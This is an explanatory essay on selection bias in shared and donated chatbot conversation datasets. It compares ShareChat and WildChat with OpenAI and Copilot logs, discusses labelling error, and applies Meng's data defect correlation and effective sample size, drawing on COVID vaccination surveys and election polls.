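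Kawano and colleagues also propose a step for estimates split into many small groups, such as 24 topics on each of five services. It pulls imprecise estimates towards the values predicted from the other groups and the machine labels. In a test on people's satisfaction with chatbot answers, scored from 1 to 100, this cut the average width of the confidence intervals from 15 points to 7 in the groups with the least precise estimates.

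### Why these corrections do not repair selection

All these methods estimate the model's errors from the chats that people labelled and assume its errors elsewhere are similar. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) therefore requires that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population and that the model has not trained on the labelled cases. For the same reason, an analyst who rewrites a prompt until it does well on 100 messages needs to measure the model's errors on new messages.

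Kawano and colleagues show that estimates can be biased when the labelled cases are not a random sample. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 chatbot responses from 1 to 100, often seeing several responses and choosing one to continue with. The researchers drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as chosen ones, then estimated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. The correlation between being in the sample and the rating was only about 0.03, but the bias persisted as they added labels, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95 percent of the time.

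Prediction-powered inference did not fix this, even though a language model had predicted every rating. Participants gave the responses they chose 81.7 points on average and the others 54.1, a gap of about 28 points, but the gap in the model's predictions was only about 5. The samples therefore contained too many low ratings that the model had not predicted. The correction lowered the overall estimate as if the model's predictions were too high in general. Nobody could have detected this mistake from the sampled ratings alone.

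Even if people label a random sample of shared links, the bias from unequal sharing remains. In the earlier example, where health made up 10 percent of all conversations but 5.3 percent of links, combining 1,000 such labels with machine labels for the rest would give an estimate close to 5.3 percent, with a narrow confidence interval. To estimate the 10 percent, people would have to label a random sample of all conversations, including unshared ones. Only the company could draw that sample, unless a random sample of users donated their histories.

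## Checking the result against company logs, donated histories and surveys

OpenAI has published percentages from random samples of its own logs, which an analyst can use as a benchmark (an independent estimate of the same quantity) to check a collection of ChatGPT links. The best-known benchmark of this kind for chatbots comes from OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the study randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and July 2025. (OpenAI's announcement gives 1.5 million conversations, apparently meaning messages.) All the messages came from logged-in adults with personal accounts.

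Yan and colleagues concluded from ShareChat, their collection of shared links, that information seeking is the main reason people use chatbots. In OpenAI's sample it ranked third, at 21.3 percent of messages, behind practical guidance such as tutoring and how-to advice (28.3 percent) and writing (28.1 percent).

### Shared ChatGPT messages and OpenAI's sample

The table compares the ChatGPT part of ShareChat with OpenAI's figures for the whole period of its study and for the middle of 2025.

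| | Shared ChatGPT messages | OpenAI, May 2024 to July 2025 | OpenAI, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 34.2% | 21.3% | about 24% |
| Writing | 10.6% | 28.1% | about 24% |
| Information messages per writing message | 3.2 | 0.76 | 1.0 |

If the labels mean the same thing in both sources, dividing the ratios in the last row shows that an information-seeking message was 3.2 times as likely as a writing message to enter ShareChat by the mid-2025 figures, and 4.3 times as likely by the figures for the whole period. This difference is plausible because someone who asks ChatGPT to improve an email can paste the result wherever it is needed, while an answer to a factual question may interest other people as it stands.

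The size of the difference depends on the dates compared. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports that information seeking rose from 14 to 24 percent of ChatGPT use in a year, while writing fell from 36 to 24 percent. Measured against the start of that year, the factor would be 8.3. ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations run from May 2023 to August 2025, and OpenAI's study doesn't cover the first year of that period.

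ShareChat records the time of nearly every ChatGPT turn, so an analyst could make the comparison month by month. If information-seeking messages were always 3.2 times as likely as writing messages to enter the collection, the links from mid-2024 should contain about 1.3 of them for each writing message, and the links from mid-2025 about 3.2. If the ratio in the links hardly changed, either sharing habits shifted during the year or the labels are wrong.

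### Could the labels explain the gap?

The small model that labelled ShareChat left an average of 19.0 percent of messages unsorted across the five services, or 17.4 percent without Claude. If most of these were writing requests, much of the gap would come from labelling rather than sharing.

If the share of unsorted messages for ChatGPT was also 17.4 percent, 77 percent of those messages would have to be writing requests for writing to reach OpenAI's mid-2025 figure of 24 percent. Practically all of them would have to be for it to reach the whole-period figure of 28.1 percent. Even then, an information-seeking message would be 1.4 to 1.6 times as likely to enter the collection as a writing message, because the collection's share for information seeking is higher than OpenAI's.

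Writing makes up only 13 percent of the messages the model did sort, so it would be surprising if it made up 77 percent of the rest. One reason to take the idea seriously, though, is that Yan and colleagues, checking a different analysis by hand, noticed that models often went wrong when a user pasted in an article or a message without any instruction. Many of those users probably wanted the text edited or summarised, which counts as writing, but the labelling prompt also lets the model answer "unclear". ShareChat is public, so anyone could check by reading 100 random unsorted ChatGPT messages. The standard error would be at most 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 13 percent from 77 percent.

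Labelling errors could also have inflated the count of information-seeking messages. The prompt gives "What is regenerative agriculture?" as an example of a request for specific information, but "How do black holes work?" as an example of tutoring, which belongs to practical guidance. A model that confused the two categories could label many guidance messages as information seeking.

Together, the two errors could produce the whole gap without any difference in sharing, but only if they were very one-sided. The model would have to miss 13 to 18 writing requests in every 100 messages. It made 18 errors of all kinds in its test on 100 messages, so at that rate at least 13 of every 18 mistakes would have to be missed writing requests. Some difference in sharing is therefore the more likely explanation, although the true factor may be well below three.

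Writing also had nearly the same share on three of the services, at 10.6 percent on ChatGPT, 10.6 percent on Gemini and 11.4 percent on Grok. People may be equally unwilling to share their writing on all three, or the labeller may have missed the same kinds of request everywhere. OpenAI publishes its labelling instructions in full alongside its data (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*), so an analyst could run them on the shared links with a stronger model and see whether the gap shrinks.

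### Copilot users and WildChat

Hicke and Tomlinson used the same labeller and instructions on a company's logs and on a public collection, so differences in labelling method can't explain their results. The logs came from Bing Copilot, the chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine, and covered people who used it in English between January and September 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson wanted to follow people from their first conversation, but the logs did not mark it, so they removed everyone who appeared in the first three months and treated the rest as new users.

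They then drew two samples. One contained about 1,000 random conversations from each day between April and September, 175,061 in all. The other contained every conversation of 11,905 people, with about 250 people for each number of days they had used Copilot, from one day up to 50 or more. Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample of users would have included few of the heaviest users.

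The comparison used WildChat conversations from before September 2024, a cutoff that excludes most of the automated traffic. GPT-4o-mini sorted every conversation into one of 30 subjects. The table shows some of the results. Low-activity users were active on 1 to 10 days and high-activity users on 26 or more.

| Subject | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity |
|---|---|---|---|
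| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Law and politics | 3.4% | 4.2% | 3.5% |

Occasional visitors to WildChat asked about programming nearly three times as often as occasional Copilot users, and about creative writing six times as often. They rarely asked about travel or their homes. On most of these subjects, they were closer to Copilot's heaviest users than to its occasional ones. Hicke and Tomlinson think this is because WildChat ran on Hugging Face, a website for people who build AI systems.

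To measure the difference over all subjects at once, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two lists of shares, *p* and *q*, with their average *m*:

divergence = ½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*m*)

The measure is zero if the two lists are identical. For subjects, Hicke and Tomlinson report 0.28 between WildChat and low-activity Copilot users, and 0.19 between WildChat and high-activity users. For purposes, such as looking up a fact or generating text, the figures are 0.34 and 0.26. Applying the formula to their published subject shares for low-activity users gives 0.08, whose square root is 0.29, so the reported figures appear to be square roots, which can't exceed 0.83. Creative writing and programming account for more than half of the 0.08, so most other subjects differ much less.

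Some trends also went in opposite directions in Copilot and WildChat. Information gathering, which covers requests for research or comparisons rather than single facts, rose from 12.7 to 19.2 percent of Copilot conversations over the six months but fell from 22.7 to 11.3 percent in WildChat. Copilot users also sent more messages per conversation and wrote longer sentences over time, while both measures dropped slightly in WildChat. Text generation rose and simple fact-finding fell on both services. WildChat's figures cover almost 18 months, so part of the disagreement may be due to the different periods.

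In the Copilot histories, individual users hardly changed their habits, and most of the change in the totals came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. The changes over the whole user base were about three times as large as those within individual histories. An analyst who has only anonymous shared links can't tell whether people changed what they asked or different people began to share.

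Copilot may be a poor benchmark for ChatGPT. At the start of the study, 62.4 percent of Copilot conversations were simple look-ups, as one might expect from a chatbot inside a search engine. Rijo reports that help with programming, maths and data analysis made up 13.5 percent of ChatGPT requests in July 2024. The three matching subjects add up to 9.6 percent for low-activity Copilot users and 18.4 percent for low-activity WildChat visitors. The odds of a technical conversation in WildChat are therefore 2.1 times as high as on Copilot but only 1.4 times as high as on ChatGPT. These figures are rough because OpenAI counts messages, while Hicke and Tomlinson average over users.

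Yan and colleagues suggest using WildChat and ShareChat together because their biases differ. WildChat's users knew they were being recorded, while ShareChat's users decided afterwards which conversations to share. The true figure lies between two biased estimates only if they err in opposite directions. For writing they apparently do, but the range is too wide to be useful. Text generation had reached 55.3 percent of WildChat conversations by August 2024, and writing made up 10.6 percent of the shared ChatGPT messages. OpenAI's own figure for writing was 34.1 percent in July 2024, though the categories don't match exactly.

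### What donated histories add

For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, 300 people donated 138,231 conversations containing about 825,000 turns. The donors came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They lived in the United States, Germany, Italy, France or Spain, had at least 100 conversations, and had used ChatGPT over at least 90 days.

These rules excluded everyone who had tried ChatGPT only a few times or used it only occasionally. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million supposed users would have qualified. The sample also lacked people outside the five countries, people who don't take paid studies, and people unwilling to share their chats. The donors differed from ChatGPT's users in ways that can be checked, such as gender. Women made up 37 percent of the donors who described themselves as female or male, while OpenAI reported that by July 2025, 52 percent of users whose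 first names suggested a gender had typically feminine names.

Despite these differences, the donations help show whether conversations in ShareChat are longer than those in WildChat because people prefer to share their longer chats. The donors' conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 5.28 for the shared ChatGPT conversations, so the shared chats are not unusually long by the standards of regular ChatGPT users. WildChat's conversations are unusually short. A sample of 300 WildChat visitors who met the donors' activity rules still averaged only 2.6 turns, which suggests that the website, rather than a lack of regular users, explains the short conversations.

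Donors' requests also changed in the same direction as those in OpenAI's logs. Programming's share of donors' conversations was 52 percent lower with GPT-4o than with the earlier GPT-3.5, and technical requests in OpenAI's data fell from 13.5 percent in July 2024 to 4.6 percent in September 2026. The two sources reached people in such different ways that they are unlikely to share a selection bias, so the decline in technical requests through ordinary ChatGPT accounts is probably real. It may still partly reflect programmers moving to other products, such as OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which neither source covers.

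Donors could also earn an extra dollar by handing over the list of conversations they had shared. With that list and the full history, a researcher could calculate each topic's relative sharing rate without company logs, at least for the first and probably most important step of selection.

Whether 300 donors are enough depends on how often they share. Suppose they shared one conversation in 200, or about 690 in all. Health accounts for 10.1 percent of the donated conversations, so about 70 of the shared ones would concern health if donors shared all subjects at the same rate. If they shared health conversations half as readily as others, the number would be about 37, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large. If they shared only one conversation in 1,000, the expected numbers would be 14 and 7, which are too close to tell apart. The test would also be weaker if a few donors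 shared a great deal.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* reports no analysis of these lists, and apparently nobody else has published one. Even a large study of this kind would cover only the decision to press share. It couldn't distinguish someone who sends a link to a friend from someone who posts it on a forum, though only the forum link is likely to reach a search engine or an archive.

### Surveys of what people say they do

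Surveys can include people who have never used a chatbot, who don't appear in any log. *Bowling with ChatGPT* cites a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which found that 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using such systems by 2024. A company can't easily tell from its own account counts how many people have several accounts or use several companies' chatbots.

Surveys are less reliable about what people use chatbots for, because people forget ordinary uses and may hide embarrassing ones. *Bowling with ChatGPT* cites 2025 research finding that people systematically under-report their AI use because they want to make a good impression. A student who would never share a link to an essay that ChatGPT wrote may not admit to it in a questionnaire either, so surveys and shared conversations can agree even when both are wrong.

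The 300 donors also reported their main reasons for using ChatGPT. Seventy-one percent named learning and education, 67 percent daily life and decisions, 46 percent entertainment and casual conversation, and 45 percent medical advice. Health accounted for 10.1 percent of their conversations, which is compatible with the 45 percent figure because one counts conversations and the other counts people. Donors averaged 461 conversations each, so if only those who named medical advice had asked about health, they would have had about 100 health conversations each.

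A researcher who has both survey answers and donated histories from the same people can compare them person by person. If a donor did not report seeking medical advice but had 50 conversations about symptoms, that would be evidence of under-reporting, or at least of a different idea of what counts as advice. The error among the public would probably be at least as large as among donors, because people willing to hand over a complete chat history have less to hide than those who refuse.

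Survey researchers can also hide individual answers. In a list experiment, half of the respondents see four harmless activities and report only how many they have done. The other half do the same with a list that adds a sensitive activity, such as confiding in a chatbot about a relationship. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who have done the sensitive activity, but one person's count usually doesn't reveal whether they have.

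This protection makes the estimate less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, then 1,000 people in each half give a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. Asking the same 2,000 people directly would give a standard error of about 1 point if the true share were 30 percent. A list experiment is therefore worthwhile only if misreporting would shift the direct estimate by several points.

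Surveys could also ask whether people have ever created a link to a chat, what the chat was about and where they sent it. The answers would have the same errors of memory and embarrassment, but they would cover people whose links never reached an archive.

### A ranking made from online posts

In 2025, Harvard Business Review published a ranking of the uses of generative AI that put therapy and companionship first. The ranking relied on posts in online forums such as Reddit and Quora. In OpenAI's study, 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection.

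People post about experiences that surprised or moved them, and rarely about routine ones such as having ChatGPT shorten an email. The difference in posting rates need not be very large to change a ranking. In a list of 100 uses, one that accounted for 1.9 percent of messages could come first with 5 percent of posts if people posted about it 2.7 times as often per message as they did about the other uses.

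The result also depends on how the author divides up the uses. Writing would probably rank high as a single entry, but it can drop from the top if emails, essays, speeches and translations are counted separately while therapy and companionship are counted together. Rankings taken from shared links have the same weakness, even if every label is correct.

OpenAI's low figure does not show that few people turn to ChatGPT for emotional support. The table lists several measures of related uses.

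| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Donors: conversations about mental health | 5.7% |
| Donors: turns in which the person treated ChatGPT as a companion | 14.2% |
| Donors: people with at least one such turn in a month, by mid-2025 | nearly 70% |

The categories differ. For example, role play accounts for 43.3 percent of the companion conversations, and OpenAI puts it in a separate category. But most of the range comes from counting different things. A person who has one painful conversation a month adds very little to the share of messages but counts as a full person in the last row.

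The last row is also the most sensitive to labelling errors. The donors averaged roughly 117 turns a month. If the labeller wrongly marked just 1 percent of turns as companionship, someone with that many turns who never sought company would still have a 69 percent chance of getting at least one such label in the month. The figure in the last row rose from around 40 percent in 2024, but an increase in turns alone could explain part of that rise. Labelling errors affect the share of turns less, because a false-positive rate of 1 percent adds at most one percentage point to it.

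### What the company figures leave out

A benchmark can also be wrong, or describe different people from those in the collection. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI's study excludes people under 18, people who use ChatGPT without logging in, and business and education accounts. The Signals data that OpenAI now regularly publishes leave out people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their chats. Some of the people left out may still create shared links.

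The missing groups could explain the excess of information seeking in ShareChat only if they sought information unusually often. If they supplied a fifth of the shared ChatGPT messages and the rest matched OpenAI's mid-2025 figure of 24 percent, they would have to devote 75 percent of their messages to information seeking to bring the total to 34.2 percent. That is a higher share than Perplexity, a chatbot built around search, reaches in ShareChat. If they supplied half of the messages, they would need 44 percent, which is more plausible but still far above any figure OpenAI has published for ChatGPT as a whole.

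OpenAI's October 2026 version of the data uses 1 million messages a month, up from 100,000 in the first release. For a share of 21.4 percent, this reduces the standard error from 0.13 to 0.04 percentage points, but the larger sample still leaves out the same people. *How Organizations Use AI*, a separate 2026 study, covers organisations that use ChatGPT, but to combine the two, an analyst would need to know how many messages each group sends.

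The benchmark also changes over time. Rijo reports that writing fell from 34.1 percent of requests in July 2024 to 21.4 percent in September 2026, while work-related requests fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that information seeking now makes up about one message in five, a smaller increase than the earlier data showed. Anyone comparing links from 2024 with the newest figures would mistake two years of change for selection bias.

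Outsiders can't read the messages, so they depend on the totals that OpenAI publishes. In its launch report for Signals, OpenAI (2026) says it releases these only for sufficiently large groups, which makes them useful for checking common uses but little help with rare ones. Someone who finds 40 shared conversations about planning a funeral has no official figure to compare them with, and must use donated histories or a survey, or claim only that the use exists.

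The next table sets out how each source selects its people or conversations and where its results match those of the others.

| Source | What gets in | Agreement and disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ChatGPT links in ShareChat | Conversations that a user shared and an archive saved | Length close to that of donated chats; more information seeking and much less writing than in OpenAI's logs |
| OpenAI's logs | Random messages from adults with personal accounts, without those who refused training | Technical requests decline, as among donors |
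| Bing Copilot logs | Random new users of the English version in 2024 | More look-ups and fewer technical requests than ChatGPT; some trends opposite to WildChat's |
| WildChat | Visitors to a free website who agreed to recording | Far more programming and fiction than Copilot; closer to ChatGPT on technical subjects |
| Donated histories | Paid volunteers with at least 100 conversations | Fewer women than among ChatGPT's users; more emotional use than in OpenAI's logs, partly because the categories differ |
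| Surveys | People willing to answer | Count people and not messages; likely to miss the same embarrassing uses as shared links |
| Ranking from forum posts | People who wrote about their use | Puts therapy and companionship first, against 1.9 percent of messages in OpenAI's logs |

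## How a huge selected sample can carry less information than a tiny random one

Writing accounts for 10.6 percent of the ChatGPT messages in ShareChat, the collection of shared links, and for about 24 percent of messages in OpenAI's logs from mid-2025. The usual formula for sampling error gives the ShareChat figure a margin of about ±0.2 percentage points, far smaller than the gap between the two figures. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed how to convert such a gap into the size of a random sample that would be about as accurate. By this measure, the 102,740 shared ChatGPT conversations are about as useful as 10 messages picked at random from all ChatGPT use for estimating how much of that use is writing.

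### The three factors in an error

Meng's result follows from algebra alone. An analyst has collected *n* messages from a population of *N*. For each message in the population, *G* is 1 if it is a writing request and 0 otherwise, and *R* is 1 if it was collected and 0 otherwise. Across the population, the average of *G* is the true share of writing requests, *p*, and the average of *R* is the fraction collected, *f* = *n*/*N*.

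The writing share in the collection is the average of *R* × *G* over the whole population, divided by *f*. Its error is therefore

error = average(*R* × *G*)/*f* − *p* = (average(*R* × *G*) − *f* × *p*)/*f*

The numerator is the covariance of *R* and *G*, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing it by *f* gives √((1 − *f*)/*f*). The standard deviation of *G* is *σ* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The result is Meng's identity:

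error = data defect correlation × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

The data defect correlation is the correlation, across the target population, between being in the collection and having the trait. It is negative if messages with the trait are less likely to be collected than the rest, and zero if collection is unrelated to the trait. The last factor, *σ*, depends only on the population. It is 0.5 if half the messages have the trait and 0.1 if 1 percent do.

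The middle factor depends on the share of the population the analyst holds. It is about 0.1 for 99 percent, 1 for half, 10 for 1 percent and 1,000 for one message in a million. Because (1 − *f*)/*f* equals (*N* − *n*)/*n*, the factor grows with the population if the collection stays the same size. When the collection is a small share of the population, quadrupling the population roughly doubles the factor.

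Pollsters can normally ignore population size because random sampling makes the first factor, the correlation, shrink as the second grows. In a random sample, the correlation differs from zero only by chance, and its typical size is 1/√(*N* − 1). For a small sample from a large population, the product is then about (1/√*N*) × √(*N*/*n*) × *σ*, or *σ*/√*n*, which is the familiar standard error. When people choose what to share, the correlation need not shrink as the population grows.

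In the earlier made-up case of health conversations, 950,000 public links out of 100 million conversations gave a share of 5.3 percent instead of the true 10 percent. With *f* at 0.0095, the middle factor is 10.2, and *σ* is 0.3, so the error of −4.7 points corresponds to a data defect correlation of −0.015. This correlation cuts the measured share nearly in half, though most researchers would dismiss one that small.

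Size helps when a collection covers most of its population. Meng's paper grew out of the question of whether to trust a 1 percent survey with a 60 percent response rate or a non-random dataset covering 80 percent of the population. The middle factor in Meng's error formula is 12.9 for the survey and 0.5 for the dataset, so the dataset gives the smaller error unless its correlation is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. A nearly complete leaked database has the same advantage, unlike collections of shared links.

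### From an error to an effective sample size

A random sample of *m* messages has an expected squared error of about *σ*²/*m*. Setting this equal to the squared error of the collection and solving for *m* gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = *σ*²/error² = *f*/((1 − *f*) × correlation²)

Replacing the error with Meng's three factors cancels *σ* and produces the second version. Unlike the earlier correction for clustering, it accounts for bias as well as chance. For the health links the result is 0.09/0.0474², or 40, so the 950,000 conversations give an estimate about as accurate as 40 random ones would.

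Even an enormous collection can have a small effective sample size. If the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity measured is 0.05, data on half the American electorate in 2016, about 115 million people, carry at most as much information as 400 random observations.

Meng used the 2016 presidential election to estimate the correlation between answering a survey and voting for a particular candidate. He compared the official results in each state with the raw samples of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, which had interviewed 64,600 people online. The correlation averaged about −0.005 for Donald Trump and was close to zero for Hillary Clinton. Meng then imagined pooling the polls from the end of the campaign, which he guessed had together reached up to 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. If that pool also had a correlation of −0.005, it would be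 about as accurate as a random sample of 400 voters. Its true margin of error would be about ±5 points, while the usual formula would give ±0.06 points.

As a biased sample grows, its margin of error narrows around the wrong value. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A small biased sample does less harm because its wide margin may still include the true value.

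### The writing share

The table shows the formulas' results for two topics in ShareChat, using both benchmarks from OpenAI's study. The correlations are based on the assumption that the collection holds one message in a million.

| Topic | Shared ChatGPT messages | OpenAI's logs | Correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10.6% | 24% (mid-2025) | −0.0003 | 10 |
| Writing | 10.6% | 28.1% (whole period) | −0.0004 | 7 |
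| Seeking information | 34.2% | 24% (mid-2025) | +0.0002 | 18 |
| Seeking information | 34.2% | 21.3% (whole period) | +0.0003 | 10 |

For the first row, *σ*² is 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182 and the squared error is 0.134² = 0.018, so the effective sample size is 0.182 / 0.018, or about 10. This doesn't depend on the fraction collected, which is a guess. One in a million is probably about right. The shared ChatGPT conversations contain 542,148 turns, so at that fraction the population would be 542 billion prompts, or seven months' worth at 2.5 billion a day.

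The naive margin of ±0.2 points comes from treating each of the 102,740 conversations as one random draw. Yan and colleagues labelled every user message separately, and counting messages instead would narrow the margin to less than ±0.1. The collection differs from the mid-2025 benchmark by about 70 times the wider margin.

The correlation of −0.0003 reflects strong selection. The collection holds so little of the population that the correlation cannot be large, whatever people do. Even if nobody ever shared a writing request, it would be only −0.0006. The relative sharing rate is a more informative description of what users did. In the first row, a writing message was about 0.38 times as likely to enter the collection as any other message.

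Labelling errors may account for part of the gap. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, point out that a correlation calculated from the total error also includes measurement error. It then measures overall data quality and is no longer strictly a correlation, but the effective sample size remains valid. The effective sample size of 10 therefore applies to the links together with their labels. If a better model labelled 20 percent of the links as writing, it would rise to about 110, which is still tiny beside the number of conversations.

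### Two surveys that were too large to look wrong

Between January and May 2021, three online surveys asked American adults about COVID-19 vaccination. Bradley and colleagues compared the results with an unusually good benchmark, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of first doses that states reported over the same period. None of the surveys used that count to adjust its results.

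| Survey | Responses | Whom it invited | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Random samples of active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | Random households with a phone number or email address on file | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | Members of a panel that Ipsos recruits by post from random addresses | 4.2 points |

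The confidence intervals of the smallest survey, Axios–Ipsos, contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. Delphi–Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph, and its estimates had an effective sample size of less than 10 in April. Late reports could make the CDC's count inaccurate, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the comparison with the benchmark 5 percent higher and lower. Delphi–Facebook then overestimated by 14 to 20 percentage points and Axios–Ipsos by 1 to 7, so the ranking of the surveys by accuracy did not depend on small errors in the count.

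Both large surveys invited people at random, but from incomplete lists, and most people did not answer. Adults with no education beyond high school made up 39 percent of the population but only 21 percent of Delphi–Facebook's sample, even after weighting by age and gender. In one Household Pulse wave, 39 percent of this group had received a vaccine, compared with 67 percent of people with postgraduate degrees. Household Pulse weighted by education and race but still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 percentage points.

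To see how much the weighting mattered, Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, as Delphi–Facebook had done. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Delphi–Facebook in the same period, so most of the difference must have come from how the surveys found their respondents. Ipsos had given tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. Its question was also worded differently, which may explain some of the remaining gap. Two of three other small and medium-sized online surveys also missed the CDC's figure, so a small sample does not guarantee accuracy.

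Delphi–Facebook's designers had recommended using their survey to compare places, groups and dates, and treating its individual figures with caution, but the comparisons were wrong as well. The errors of both large surveys grew from a few points in January to their May levels, so both exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Delphi–Facebook's ranking of the states agreed only weakly with the CDC's in March, with a rank correlation of 0.31, though the correlation rose to 0.78 by May. Bradley and colleagues note that the data defect correlation can rise even if each person's willingness to answer stays the same. Once nearly everyone could get a vaccine, having one depended more on personal choice, and the same habits could lead people both to get vaccinated and to answer surveys. Something similar could happen with shared links if new groups of users took up a topic and liked to share it.

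In 1936, the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than 2.3 million answers for its presidential election poll and forecast that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won with about 60 percent of the vote, about 20 points more than the poll had forecast. That makes the poll's effective sample size 0.24/0.2², or six voters.

### Where the identity stops helping

An analyst can calculate a data defect correlation only after learning the true answer. Everything in a collection has *R* equal to 1, so the collection can't show how the missing messages differ. Meng concludes that the sample itself offers no direct way to estimate the correlation, because anyone who could estimate it would also know the error. The identity can therefore explain an error afterward, but correcting one requires outside information or an assumption about who shares.

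One possible source for an estimate of this correlation is an earlier case in which the true result became known. Chooi (2026) repeated Meng's analysis for the 2024 election in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, using the successor to the same survey. Among confirmed voters, the correlation between supporting Trump and being in the sample was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. The state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, yet all had effective sample sizes between 12 and 22. Texas had 48 times as many respondents as Wyoming, but its effective sample size was 19 and Wyoming's was 17.

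Chooi then applied the average correlation from 2016 to the 2024 samples, using only information available before the vote. The typical error in estimates of Trump's share of a state's vote fell from 13 points to 5. Chooi attributes this improvement to the correlations being similar in both years and warns that they may diverge, especially if the survey changes how it finds respondents.

Borrowing the correlation works less well for chat collections because it depends on the fraction collected. A random tenth of ShareChat's ChatGPT messages would still have a writing share of about 10.6 percent, but the middle factor would be 3.2 times as large, so the correlation would have to shrink to −0.0001. Applying the original −0.0003 to this smaller set would give an error of −42 points and an estimated true writing share of 53 percent. The survey's 2016 correlation could be reused in 2024 partly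 because the samples were similar in size, with about 65,000 and 60,000 people. For collections of different sizes, it is better to borrow the relative sharing rate of 0.38, provided that users share in the same way.

A correlation found for one topic also doesn't carry over to another. Writing and information seeking have correlations of opposite sign in the same ShareChat messages, just as Trump's and Clinton's voters had different correlations in the same survey. An analyst who knows both values still can't determine how readily people share conversations about funerals or divorce. A sample that matches the benchmark on one topic may still be biased on others. Bradley and colleagues argue that a single large bias shows the whole sample is unrepresentative. Researchers who use it for anything else then need evidence that what they measure is unrelated to whatever distorted the sample.

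### Does the size of the population really matter?

The identity implies that the error divided by the standard error of a random sample of the same size equals √(*N* − 1) × correlation. If the correlation stays fixed, this ratio grows with the square root of the population, which Meng calls the law of large populations. In the 2016 data, errors in estimates of Trump's vote share, measured in standard errors, grew with the number of voters in a state at about the predicted rate.

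Little (2023), in *The “Law of Large Populations” Does Not Herald a Paradigm Shift*, rejects the emphasis on population size. Little, a statistician, writes the bias differently:

bias = (1 − *f*) × (average in the collection − average outside it)

In this version, the overall error depends on the size of the sample and on how the people in it differ from everyone else, and *N* has no separate role. For the health links, the formula gives 0.9905 × (5.26 − 10.05), or −4.7 points, the same as Meng's identity.

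The two formulas always give the same error for a given collection. They lead to different expectations when an analyst compares populations, because Meng holds the correlation fixed, while Little's version makes it natural to hold the difference between sharers and non-sharers fixed. Suppose chatbot use doubles and people go on sharing each topic at the same rate. The number of links also doubles, the fraction collected stays the same, and the measured share is wrong by as many points as before, but the margin of error narrows by about 30 percent. For shared links, Meng's law is therefore best read as a warning about margins of error, since a larger population does not by itself make the measured share less accurate.

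Bradley and colleagues had already narrowed the law. They argue that the relevant population is the one in which selection first becomes biased. For Household Pulse this may be all 255 million American adults, because the survey could not reach households without contact details. If Axios–Ipsos became biased only when about half of the people it invited failed to answer, its relevant population was about 2,000. The square roots of these numbers are about 16,000 and 45, so the same correlation would produce a far larger error in Household Pulse, measured in standard errors. This favours data donation if a company helps with recruitment. If the company invited 2,000 random users to donate their histories and 1,000 agreed, the relevant population would be 2,000 people. With shared links, users choose what to share from the start, so the relevant population is everything they have ever typed.

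Little's article replied to the political scientist Michael Bailey, who wants pollsters to rebuild their methods around Meng's equation. The usual adjustments assume that, among people of the same age, education and so on, those who answer a poll are like those who don't. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, notes that weighting does not address cases in which the trait being measured affects who answers.

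Bailey proposes an extension to look for this problem without knowing the truth. The pollster randomly assigns some people to discuss politics and lets others choose between politics and sports. If support for a candidate differs between those assigned to politics and those who chose it, willingness to answer probably depends on how people vote. A chatbot company, unlike outsiders, could run a similar test by giving a random half of its users a more prominent share button and comparing the topics of the links from each half.

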